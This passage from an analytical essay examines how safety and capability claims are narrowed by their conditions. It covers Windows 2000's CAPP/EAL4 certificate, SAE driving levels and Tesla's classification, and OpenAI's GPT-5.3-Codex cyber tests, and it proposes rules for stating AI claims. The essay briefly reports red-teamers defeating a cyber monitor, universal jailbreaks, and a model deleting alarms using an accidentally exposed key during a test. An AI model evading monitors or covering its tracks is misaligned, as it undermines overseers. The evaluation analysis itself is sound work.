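An EAL therefore measures confidence. A product with very modest security functions can reach a high level if the evaluators check those functions thoroughly. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gave a contrived example in an essay in the RISKS Digest (2002). A customer needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor builds software that very reliably paints it red, and gets it certified at EAL4. The certificate is correct even though the software is useless to that customer.

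In ISO/IEC 17000's terms, the target of evaluation is the object, the security target contains the specified requirements, and the certificate is the attestation. A vendor that writes its own security target has a good deal of control over the object and the requirements. Wilk (2002) wrote in a mailing-list discussion of the Windows certificate, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, that a vendor can narrow its security target to the minimum it wants certified.

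### The Windows 2000 certificate

Microsoft submitted Windows 2000 for evaluation under the American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). A commercial laboratory, Science Applications International Corporation, evaluated the product, and NIAP's validators monitored the evaluation. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (25 October 2002) gives the result as EAL4, augmented with a requirement on how Microsoft fixes flaws. It also records that the product conformed to the Controlled Access Protection Profile, version 1.d.

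The US National Security Agency had written that profile, the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), three years earlier. It was for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, not for systems that had to withstand determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. The agency assumed that administrators were neither careless nor hostile, and that any other system the product communicated with was under the same management and security rules. The second assumption did not hold for a computer exchanging data with strangers over the internet.

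The certificate also covered only three editions of Windows 2000, with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on listed hardware. Redmond Channel Partner pointed out that the evaluators had not examined e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions or Terminal Services, which lets people work on a machine remotely. An administrator who changed one of the specified settings could no longer say that the system met the certified level.

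Microsoft (2002) announced the certificate on 29 October, giving the level as EAL4 and describing the award as covering the "broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The evaluation had covered some demanding features, including virtual private networks and single sign-on. But the announcement omitted the name of the profile and the assumption about users, so a customer who read only the announcement would have had no reason to suspect that the claim excluded hostile attackers.

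Shapiro argued that a level on its own gave buyers no useful information, and that people should always write the result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials first. He paraphrased the profile's assumptions as advice not to connect the machine to the internet, run e-mail, or install software unless you completely trust its developer. He saw little point in checking such weak requirements with great care. He granted that this was the most complete operating-system profile then standardised and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better. In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) also objected to the profile's description of its environment as "moderate" risk. He attributed the word to a kind of grade inflation among people who worried that customers would see security assurance as impossibly difficult.

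One of Shapiro's criticisms, that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, was wrong. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) quotes the official evaluation method, which requires evaluators at EAL4 to study a subset of the code, test some of the security functions independently and analyse vulnerabilities. The evaluator chooses the size of the subset and keeps sampling if the first sample raises concerns. However, the vulnerability analysis has to show resistance only to attackers with low attack potential, so the certificate still does not cover the attackers whom the profile left out.

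Jarvis's main defence was that the security target set out exactly what the evaluators had checked, and that anyone could download it. As far as he knew, nobody had said that the profile was enough for a system connected to the internet. If people compared products by EAL alone, he argued, that was not the framework's fault. Redmond Channel Partner took a similar view, and told its readers that Windows 2000 was now a "securable" operating system rather than a secure one.

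The defence holds for the certificate, which identified its profile and assumptions, but it is weaker for the announcement. Few customers will search a 121-page security target for an assumption after reading in a press release that the product passed in real-world conditions. Even a diligent reader could have been confused. NIAP's report described the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment" but added that users were not expected to be trustworthy and might try to bypass security controls, whereas the NSA had assumed that authorised users would cooperate. Both could be true if a mostly cooperative workforce included some people who might try to bypass controls, but buyers should not have to work that out.

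An independent body, not Microsoft, had fixed the profile's conditions before the evaluation, yet the certificate still had little relevance to the way many customers used the product. Reference conditions intended to stop developers from gaming levels could have the same problem, because fixing conditions in advance doesn't make them match the product's use. The body that sets them has to make sure they do.

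The case also shows that an assurance level can rise while the evaluation still excludes the same threats. The NSA had set the profile's level at EAL3. Microsoft added requirements to reach EAL4, so the evaluators did more work, but the assumptions about hostile users and outside networks didn't change. When Microsoft later had newer versions of Windows certified against the same profile, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) again advised readers to look at the profile before the level.

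### Shared profiles, exact conformance and limits on recognition

Protection profiles were optional in 2002, and the standard itself still does not require them. Jarvis explained that writing one takes time and effort from people independent of the vendors, so most vendors had no suitable profile and wrote their own security targets. Two EAL4 certificates could therefore cover different functions, different attackers and different parts of the product.

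Governments responded by putting more weight on profiles that many vendors share. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, participating countries accept one another's certificates. The original arrangement of May 2000 covered levels up to EAL4. A new version replaced it in 2014, ratified on 8 September according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). Countries now recognise certificates based on a collaborative protection profile. An international group of vendors, evaluators and government bodies writes each profile for a type of product. For any other certificate, countries recognise only components up to EAL2, plus flaw remediation.

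A vendor can still obtain a certificate at EAL4 or higher without a collaborative profile, but other members of the arrangement will recognise it only up to EAL2. Part 5 of ISO/IEC 15408 still defines the higher levels. A collaborative profile can still be demanding, since it may include assurance requirements up to EAL4. Those requirements must be the same for every product of the type, which makes the results easier to compare. Recognition of a higher level chosen by one vendor would depend much more on one evaluator's judgment, for example about how much code to sample.

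The arrangement is still growing. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts certificates but does not issue them, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

Exact conformance further limits how a vendor can depart from a profile. Vendors could traditionally claim conformance in two ways. Under demonstrable conformance, a vendor argues that its security target solves the same security problem as the profile in an equivalent or more restrictive way. Under strict conformance, it includes everything in the profile and may add more. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria added exact conformance to the main standard, after several years in a supplement. A vendor claiming exact conformance can choose among options that the profile permits, but cannot otherwise add or drop requirements.

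Exact conformance bans adding requirements as well as dropping them, because an addition lets a vendor put an impressive label on a product without changing the part that matters to the buyer. Under exact conformance to the 1999 profile, Microsoft could not have raised EAL3 to EAL4, and the natural label for Windows 2000 would have been the profile's name. NIAP adopted this approach for the American scheme, which came to accept only products that claim exact conformance to a profile it has approved.

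Under this rule, if the profile's writers did not consider a useful security feature, a vendor cannot get it certified until they revise the profile. A new type of product has no profile at all. Exact conformance also does not correct unsuitable assumptions in a profile. If every operating system had conformed exactly to the NSA's profile, the certificates would have been comparable, but none would have covered a hostile attacker on the internet.

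### Driving automation levels and the domain they leave out

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in a document called J3016. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, summarises them by how the system and the human divide the driving:

| Level | The system's part | The human's part | Operating conditions |
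|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | All of the driving | None needed |
| 1 | Steering or speed | The rest | Limited |
| 2 | Steering and speed | The rest, plus supervision of the system | Limited |
| 3 | All of the driving | Taking over on request | Limited |
| 4 | All of the driving, including reaching a safe state | None | Limited |
| 5 | All of the driving, including reaching a safe state | None | Unlimited |

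The limits in the last column are the system's operational design domain, which SAE defines as the operating conditions its makers specifically designed it for. These can include geography, weather, time of day and road type. Strictly, a level applies to a driving system, not the whole car, so one car may have both a Level 2 feature and a Level 4 feature.

Because the levels below 5 do not specify a domain, two systems at the same level can differ enormously. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) notes that one Level 4 vehicle might be able to drive itself at night while another might not. It proposes writing the level and the domain as a single string, such as "4 | US | ★ | H+ | IF | v3 | none", meaning a Level 4 system for the United States that can cope with any road users, on highways including construction sites, in ice, snow and fog, at up to 60 km/h,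 with no additional requirements. Like "CAPP/EAL4" for Windows, the string pairs a level with its scope, so a reader can see at once which conditions are missing.

The SAE levels are ordinal in one respect, since the system takes over more of the work from the human as the level rises. But SAE cautions in its explanatory notes that the numerical order implies no hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. A Level 3 system for every motorway in a country may be a greater engineering achievement than a Level 4 shuttle on a closed campus. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the domain where the system can operate, so at the top of the scale a condition on use is part of the definition of the level.

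Stating a domain precisely takes some care. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, represents the world as a list of attributes, each with its possible values. A specification is a set of statements about those attributes, and the domain is the set of situations in which all the statements are true. His example is a system for motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h:

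- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The exercise requires engineers to name each attribute and draw each boundary. It also exposes small differences that are easy to miss in ordinary language. In the example, "up to 60" includes a speed of exactly 60 km/h, but the formula excludes it. Writers of AI claims face similar questions, such as whether "without tools" allows a model to write code that a human then runs.

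Carmakers have not settled on a way to specify operational design domains. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people from car manufacturers, their suppliers, a research company and a Swedish transport authority. All 13 mentioned the lack of a standard format for these domains, and the study found that teams often didn't document their assumptions about operating conditions. One interviewee described starting with the intended uses and working out the domain from them. Another described starting with a domain, cutting the list of uses to those that fitted, and then widening the domain as the team learned what the system could do.

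Starting from the domain is a sensible way to build a system within its limits, but it becomes a problem if the company later sells the product for uses it excluded. Heyn and colleagues stress that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the domain, so there is no evidence either way about the safety of an excluded use.

### Tesla's Level 2 classification

SAE J3016 assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent, not measured performance. A prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 system even while a safety driver sits behind the wheel. This makes sense for a taxonomy, because a test cannot reveal whether a company expects drivers to supervise, but it becomes awkward when a law uses the taxonomy to assign duties. Fernández Llorca observes that J3016 itself imposes no requirements, yet more and more legal frameworks apply it.

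California's regulations for testing autonomous vehicles applied to systems at Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company testing one needed a permit, trained test drivers and insurance, and had to report collisions and each time the system disengaged or the driver took over. None of these requirements applied to Level 2 systems. In October 2020, Tesla began giving selected customers a trial version of software that could steer through city streets, as part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving".

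In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that November and December, Tesla's lawyers classified the feature as Level 2. They argued that the driver had to supervise constantly and remained responsible, and that Tesla expected this to be true of the version it would release to all customers. On that basis, the DMV accepted that the feature fell outside its autonomous-vehicle regulations. In January 2022, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations.

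The DMV's next public step came in July 2022, when it accused Tesla of misleading customers by advertising its systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars could not drive themselves. Tesla answered that it had always told drivers to pay attention. An administrative law judge ruled against the company, and in December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding that the names were misleading. It held back a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to give the company time to comply. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system. In February 2026, the DMV announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

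The regulator changed what Tesla told its customers, but the Level 2 classification had already kept the city-streets trial outside the testing rules, so customers had tried the software on public roads without the training that test drivers needed. The classification was defensible under J3016 because the system did need constant supervision. Critics could reply that a product called Full Self-Driving was plainly a step towards full automation, and that its design intent pointed to a higher level. J3016 provides no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

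An auditor in this position can at least compare what the company tells different audiences. Tesla stressed supervision to the DMV and self-driving to buyers. A reviewer of an AI claim could likewise compare the conditions in a developer's safety report with its sales pages.

Tesla's classification did not exempt it from US law on vehicle defects, which applies at every SAE level. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. A company can't avoid a duty that applies at every level by seeking a favourable classification, so AI safety frameworks can use such duties for precautions that every model needs.

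### What carries over to AI

The easiest lesson for a developer to adopt is to always print a level with its conditions, as Shapiro wanted for Windows and as Betz and colleagues propose for cars. "Below High (no tools, novice users, ten attempts)" takes up little more room in a press release than "below High". Conditions in the label are also more likely to reach readers than conditions in an appendix, because a journalist who copies the label copies the conditions too.

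The Common Criteria also separate the strength of the requirements from the rigour of the check, and AI frameworks would benefit from doing the same. A model can be rated "below High" after two days of testing or after two months of testing with fine-tuning and outside experts, and the second rating has much stronger support. A separate grade for the testing effort would show the difference. The two grades would have to stay clearly separate, because readers easily mistake an effort grade for a safety grade, as happened with Windows 2000's EAL4.

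Once a framework has reference conditions, a developer could follow the model of exact conformance by reporting the result for the listed conditions in the required form and putting any additional tests in a separate document. AI testers would need the separate document more than operating-system vendors do, because new ways of drawing out a capability appear faster than a committee can revise a list. An additional test that reveals a higher capability should count against the developer's ceiling claim at once, while a favourable result can wait for the list's next revision.

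General-purpose models pose a harder problem because they have no single intended use. Profiles work well for a smart card or a firewall, since people broadly agree on what those are for. The NSA wrote its 1999 profile for "a generalized environment", and made this manageable with assumptions that many customers broke. A profile for general-purpose models would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the same model may write marketing copy for one customer and search for software vulnerabilities for another. Validation in ISO/IEC's sense needs a specific intended use. A developer could have separate claims validated for its main products, but it would still need a reference level for unlisted uses.

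Models also gain abilities after testing in a way that certified products mostly do not. The Windows certificate applied to a fixed configuration, but frequent security fixes still caused difficulty. The scheme dealt with this by evaluating Microsoft's process for handling flaws, which, as Redmond Channel Partner understood it, spared the company a new evaluation after every fix. An AI developer could similarly ask an assessor to approve its process for deciding which new tools require a retest. But unlike a security fix, which is meant to make a product safer, a new tool is meant to make a model more capable, so exempting routine changes from testing is riskier for AI. The developer would therefore need a short list of changes that always require a test, such as letting the model run code or act without supervision.

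Carmakers can also build some of the limits into the vehicle. A Level 4 system must be able to bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, for instance by stopping safely, when it reaches the edge of its domain. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can do something comparable by blocking certain tools or users. But it cannot see everything customers do with the model's answers, and it cannot enforce any limits once it has released the weights.

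Misuse also differs from driving hazards because attackers choose their conditions, and a published list of exclusions may even help them. Excluding snow from a car's operational design domain does not make the car more likely to encounter snow. The NSA's assumption of non-hostile users is a closer parallel, since it was reasonable inside a well-run office but useless against an attacker, who would violate it. A misuse claim can safely exclude a group of people or a tool only if something other than the claim keeps that group or tool away from the model.

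## Stating the claim and its conditions in full

A test report usually contains most of a claim's conditions, scattered across method sections, table notes and appendices. To draft a claim, someone has to collect them and compare them with the product. The steps are the same for ceiling claims and floor claims:

1. Write down the hazard, the level, and whether the claim is a ceiling or a floor.
2. For each test behind the claim, record the conditions the testers used. Take them from the logs, because plans change.
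3. Beside each condition, record what the product has instead, for every product or decision that relies on the claim.
4. Where the two differ, run the missing test, give evidence that the difference doesn't matter, restrict the product, or write "not assessed".
5. Work out whether each condition probably raised or lowered the result.
6. Write one sentence with the level and the most important conditions, and attach the full list.

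Each test needs its own record of conditions. Testers might give a model a browser in the cybersecurity tests but not in the biology tests. If the drafter summarizes this as "tested with and without a browser", readers will think the testers tried both in each area.

### Nine conditions to look for

Two system cards (the reports a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards) contain an example of every condition listed below. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published on 18 December, covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, covers that model's successor.

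| Condition | What to record | Example from the two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version tested, and how it differs from the one on sale | Red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) tried to defeat GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber monitor while it was attached to earlier models |
| Tools and surroundings | Browser, code, network access, other software | OpenAI ran one biology test of GPT-5.3-Codex without browsing, to avoid contaminating the results |
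| Elicitation effort | Prompts, time, computing power, further training | Irregular, an outside security lab, allowed 1,000 turns per challenge and made the model continue when it gave up |
| Safeguards on or off | Which were active, and how the testers scored refusals | GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer to 30% of one biology test; OpenAI counts such answers as successes when it judges thresholds |
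| User skill | Who used the model, or whom the testers imitated | Skilled red-teamers found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups reported none |
| Baseline | The people, tools or models used for comparison | On one test of laboratory protocols, the median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus answers 54% |
| Pass criterion | Attempts, scoring and threshold | A model passes a simulated network attack if it succeeds once in 16 trials |
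| Deployment covered | Products, customers and channels | OpenAI accepted a lower jailbreak-resistance score for GPT-5.2-Codex because it would not offer the model for general chat |
| Date | When the tests ran, and under which version of the rules | Red-teamers' results used an older version of OpenAI's policy on high-risk cyber requests |

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. A model that scored 48% on the protocol test would beat the median expert but fall short of the experts' consensus, so a developer could truthfully describe it as either better or worse than experts.

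How much elicitation a claim needs depends on the skill of the users it covers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice, recommends as much elicitation as the relevant attackers could realistically manage with their resources. A claim about novices therefore needs less elicitation than a claim about a well-funded group. But the Forum also advises testing models with reduced refusals, because even attackers with few resources can often get round a model's safety training. It notes too that assessors usually test one model at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to carry them out. The "surroundings" in a claim therefore include other AI models.

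### What pass@k measures

Testers often let a model try a task several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the average success rate. Increasing k can raise the score but never lower it.

Testers normally estimate pass@k from a larger number of runs, n. If c of the runs succeed, the usual formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random are all failures.

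OpenAI scored its hacking puzzles with pass@12 from 16 runs. If a model solves a puzzle in only one of the 16, a random selection of 12 runs has a 12/16 chance of including that success. Pass@12 is therefore 75%, while pass@1 is about 6%. Under the rule for simulated network attacks, the same 16 runs would count as a full pass.

OpenAI says it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If that means it chose the 12 most successful runs instead of averaging over random sets, a single successful run is enough to score 100%. Stating the formula would have made clear which method OpenAI used.

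The right measure depends on the threat. An attacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed needs only one success, so pass@k with a high k fits. If defenders will catch the attacker after a few failures, the model has to succeed reliably, and pass@1 fits better. OpenAI gives this reason for using pass@1 in the test it treats as a measure of consistency.

### The cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.3-Codex

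OpenAI defines a model as having High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High in December. In February, it took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule that level out.

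Both judgments drew on the same three tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model breaks into a system or solves a puzzle to find a hidden string. CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications. The Cyber Range is OpenAI's own set of simulated networks, in which the model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI reported these conditions and results:

| Test | Conditions | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
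|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Linux machine with common attack tools; pass@12 from 16 runs | Same level | Same level |
| CVE-Bench, version 1.0 | 34 of 40 tasks; no description of the flaw; no source code; pass@1 over 3 runs | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 15 scenarios; no active defenders; one success in 16 trials is a pass | 8 passed (53%) | 12 passed (80%) |

Of the three, only the Cyber Range shows a clear gap between the models. If both models made three attempts at the same 34 CVE-Bench tasks, each made 102 attempts, and the newer model had about three more successes. A rough 95% confidence interval is 79–92% for the older model and 83–95% for the newer one. These ranges are probably too narrow because they treat the attempts as independent, but a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

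The Cyber Range may not be the test that kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model lacked the necessary "consistency", and both cards list CVE-Bench as the test of consistency. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests, but the card's text does not state what the thresholds were. If the CVE-Bench threshold lay between 87% and 90%, a handful of attempts may have decided the level. But by "consistency" OpenAI may have meant performance on the Cyber Range, since it also calls the newer model's performance there a sign of "operational consistency". The December decision also involved a review of other evidence, so it may not have depended on a single score.

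Even the Cyber Range gap partly reflects a change in the test. OpenAI added four scenarios for the February card, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of them. On the 11 older scenarios, it passed 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10, so a reviewer in December would have seen a score closer to 73% than 53%. One of the eight passes was in the Leaked Token scenario, which OpenAI later patched to remove an unintended weakness. OpenAI credits that pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the published totals add up only if it belongs to GPT-5.2-Codex. Anyone relying on such a table should recalculate its totals.

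Irregular's tests give some support to the Cyber Range result. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's network attack challenges, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the two models scored within three points on vulnerability research and evasion. But the comparison models did not all run in the same software, and GPT-5.2-thinking scored 100% on the network attacks even though it passed fewer than half of OpenAI's scenarios. Because results differ this much between test set-ups, Irregular's figures are not enough to establish whether the Cyber Range result holds.

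#### Which way the conditions point

The conditions matter most for the December ceiling claim, because OpenAI relied on it to avoid the High safeguards. OpenAI will consider a model High only if it excels on all three tests, so a condition that lowers a single score can be enough to keep the model below High.

Two of OpenAI's conditions on CVE-Bench probably lowered scores. *CVE-Bench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, distinguishes a "zero-day" setting, in which the model must find the flaw itself, from a "one-day" setting, in which it receives a public description of the flaw. OpenAI chose the zero-day setting, though real attackers also exploit published flaws that nobody has patched. It also withheld the applications' source code, which anyone can download because they are open-source. Both choices suit a test of remote discovery. Since the score was 87%, an easier setting could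 have raised it by at most 13 percentage points.

OpenAI left out six of the 40 tasks because of technical problems in adapting the benchmark. Depending on how GPT-5.2-Codex would have done on them, its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 74% to 89%.

The conditions of the Cyber Range mostly made the test easier. No defenders actively try to stop the model, and the simulated networks contain fewer distractions than real ones, although one scenario has automated detection that can lock the model out. A poor result under these conditions is good evidence for a ceiling claim. OpenAI itself points out that a good result doesn't establish whether the model would succeed against a hardened target.

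Excluding unintended solutions from the score would also favour a developer making a ceiling claim. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, deleted the alarms and reached its target. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed, and the table records a fail. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether the model has the intended skill, but real networks also contain carelessly exposed keys, and an attacker would gladly use one. A developer that excludes unintended solutions should publish how many there were, as OpenAI did here.

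OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing nearly all of these conditions, including the missing tasks, the withheld code and the number of runs. It could have reported a single percentage and left many of them out. It mainly omitted the thresholds and the identity of the six missing tasks. The benchmark's version number also matters. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of hacking agents, used version 2.1 because auditors had found problems in the original design, so a score on version 1.0 is not directly comparable with a score on a later version.

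### Kinds of limited claim

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classify the claims that developers make in safety cases. Some have no stated limits, such as "acceptably safe" or "at least as safe as the previous version". The limited ones come in several kinds:

| Type of claim | Meaning | Example, shortened from Lee and colleagues |
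|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Safe under stated conditions | Safe with text from internal sources, used by authorised employees |
| Envelope-constrained | Safe within a validated range, with a fallback outside it | Halts or hands over to a human when it detects that it has left the range |
| Capability-limited, control-based | Something outside the model prevents the harm | Can run only approved tools in an isolated environment |
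| Capability-limited, intrinsic | The model itself cannot or will not do it | Cannot work out information beyond its approved knowledge base |

The classification is useful because the same phrase can express different claims. "Safe without tools" might mean that testers used no tools, which is a constrained claim, or that the product cannot connect to any, which is a control-based claim. The constrained claim needs evidence that the condition holds in use. The control-based claim requires inspecting the mechanism or trying to break it. To make an envelope-constrained claim, the company must show that it would detect an unauthorised tool and that the system would then stop.

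Lee and colleagues' intrinsic category includes both inability and trained refusal. This is too broad for ceiling claims, because refusals can support only a floor claim. A developer should therefore specify whether it means inability or trained refusal.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. At most 10% of the studies connected a claim to monitoring after release. They therefore recommend that every safety-case template state its comparators, its thresholds, and which changes require revalidating the claim.

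### STREAM and the claim inventory

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), contains the most detailed checklist for reporting test conditions. Its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, written with advice from 23 experts, cover the threat, how the test was built, elicitation, results, baselines and interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

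Several criteria correspond to the nine conditions. The developer must identify the model version and the safeguards active during the test. For full credit, it must also describe how much effort the testers put into bypassing those safeguards, for instance in hours. It must list prompting methods and tools and, for full credit, the limits on time or output. When testers use only part of a benchmark, the developer must give the original number of tasks and explain how the testers chose the subset to get full credit. OpenAI's "34 out of the 40", with the reason given, is a fairly good disclosure by that standard.

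Two other requirements matter for narrow claims. A developer must report results under major safety-relevant variations, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that nobody tested them. It must also put this information in the report itself, so a condition explained only in a separate paper earns no credit. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether the testers chose those scores before or after the test.

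A developer can still score well on STREAM with a bad test, because it covers only how well the test is reported. But outsiders can apply the criteria without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) used STREAM to examine reports, published before the standard existed, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

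*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require a "claim inventory" with every paper that makes frontier AI safety claims. For each claim, submitters would list its scope, the material needed to check it, how much of that material they will disclose, and the remaining uncertainty. The scope covers the system tested, the test environment, the surrounding components and the sources of error.

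The proposal has three levels of disclosure. Authors publish their material where that is safe, show it to a confidential panel where publication would be dangerous, or keep it restricted. A claim with restricted evidence may appear as background, but it can't support a conclusion such as "below threshold". Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. This rule gives authors a reason to share their evidence, though it could also penalise a sound test that is too dangerous to share even with a panel.

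Their worked example is an invented paper on whether a model helps people make weapons. The paper claims that the model does not exceed a "medium uplift" threshold on 2,400 prompts. The testers used no agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act in steps. The invented panel accepts the claim within its scope, but adds that it covers only non-agentic use. The paper's title leaves out this condition and describes uplift as "Below Critical Capability Threshold", so anyone who cites the title will pass on a broader claim than the panel approved.

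Secrecy is seldom a good reason for omitting all the conditions. For biological safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) puts the models tested, the profile of the participants and the study's limitations in its public tier. It reserves fully specified threat models and in-depth methods for trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities for private disclosure. A developer can therefore publish "tested by biology graduates, without web access" while keeping the questions secret.

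Neither STREAM nor the claim inventory requires a developer to say who enforces a condition or what event ends the claim. Those details matter a great deal when a company uses a test result to justify releasing a product, and less in a scientific paper, which mainly reports what happened in the test.

### Ten rules for stating a claim

1. Put the scope in the same sentence as the level, as Shapiro wanted for Windows 2000, so that people who quote the level quote its scope too.

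2. Never print a bare level in a title, summary, table or press release. This is an inference from Microsoft's Windows 2000 announcement and from the title of the invented NeurIPS paper.

3. Write "not assessed" for every relevant condition that nobody tested. Readers tend to take a blank for a pass. The rule extends STREAM's requirement to report alternative conditions or admit that nobody tried them. It describes the evidence only, and an auditor's verdict on the claim is a separate matter.

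4. Give the whole pass criterion, including the number of attempts, the scoring formula, the threshold and when the developer set it. One success in 16 runs can appear as 6%, 75% or a pass. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the threshold and its timing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, adds that nearly all results need a confidence interval: 83 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of 74% to 89%.

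5. Print the result under the reference conditions beside the narrower one. Readers can then compare models that have different scopes. If the framework has no reference conditions, use the most capable configuration on sale. This is an inference from the lack of a single order among scope-limited claims, and it serves the same purpose as exact conformance in product certification.

6. State whether each important condition probably raised or lowered the result. Readers can't treat every limitation as a reason for doubt: withholding source code weakens a ceiling claim, but leaving out active defenders strengthens it. This is an inference from the GPT-5.3-Codex tests.

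7. Name an enforcer for each condition that limits use. It might be a filter, an identity check or a clause in a contract, and readers can judge how far to trust it. If there is no enforcer, the condition describes the test and says nothing about how customers will use the product. Lee and colleagues require evidence that boundaries hold; naming the enforcer is an inference from that.

8. Name the event that ends the claim. It could be a new tool, further training, a better elicitation method or a fixed date. Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because outsiders often find better ways to use a model within months of its release. Lee and colleagues also want safety cases to list the changes that trigger revalidation.

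9. Claim no more than an independent person can check. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this to restricted evidence. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to a third party and printing that party's statement in the report.

10. List the decisions that rely on the claim. A reviewer can then see whether the developer is using it outside its scope. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the contexts it applies to; listing the decisions is an inference from the definition of gaming.

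A claim that follows all ten rules is longer than most people will read, so it needs a short version for general use and a full version for reviewers. The extra work should be modest when the testers have kept good records. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. A more serious concern is ISED's warning that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. A developer could fill in every field and still choose an unhelpful test, so the rules make a narrow claim easier to recognise but don't make it relevant to the product.

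Conditions can also change which claim a developer is willing to make. OpenAI's February card contains a condition about long-range autonomy that affects when its safeguards apply to internal use, and that condition became the subject of a dispute over the framework's wording. There would have been less to dispute if the framework had stated the condition beside the High level.

### A misleading claim rewritten

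Suppose the company that tested its model without tools announces: "Our new model is below the high-risk level for cyberattacks." It sells the model with a browser and a code-running environment, and the framework's reference conditions include both. Under the rules, the announcement would become:

> Without a browser or a code-running environment, version 2.1 of our model was below the high-risk level for cyberattacks in July 2026. We have not assessed its level under the reference conditions, which include both tools. The product on sale has both.

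The company would attach the remaining details:

- Result: the model solved 4 of 40 tasks at least once in ten attempts (95% interval: 4% to 23% of similar tasks). The company set the threshold at 12 tasks in May, before testing.
- Elicitation: two engineers worked for three weeks with a version that rarely refuses. They did not assess the effect of fine-tuning.
- Likely effect of the conditions: the lack of tools probably lowered the score.
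- Enforcement: none, because every customer receives both tools.
- Evidence: an outside evaluator has seen the tasks and the logs, and its statement is in the report.
- Decisions that rely on the claim: none for the product on sale, which has high-risk safeguards until the company tests it with tools.
- Expiry: 31 January 2027, or any further training of the model, whichever comes first.

For a headline or a table, the company could shorten the claim to "below high-risk without tools; not assessed with tools".

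## Checking the conditions against the framework's published text

A developer could follow all ten rules and still rely on a condition that it thought of after seeing the test results. To catch this, a reviewer compares each condition in the claim with the version of the framework in force when testing began. Suppose the company that sells its model with a browser argues that high-risk duties cover only models that "work unsupervised for long periods". If the framework already contained those words in May and the company tested in July, the condition applies to every model. If the words first appeared in the July test report, the company may have added them to exempt this model from those duties.

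For each condition, the reviewer should find out:

- when it first appeared in the framework;
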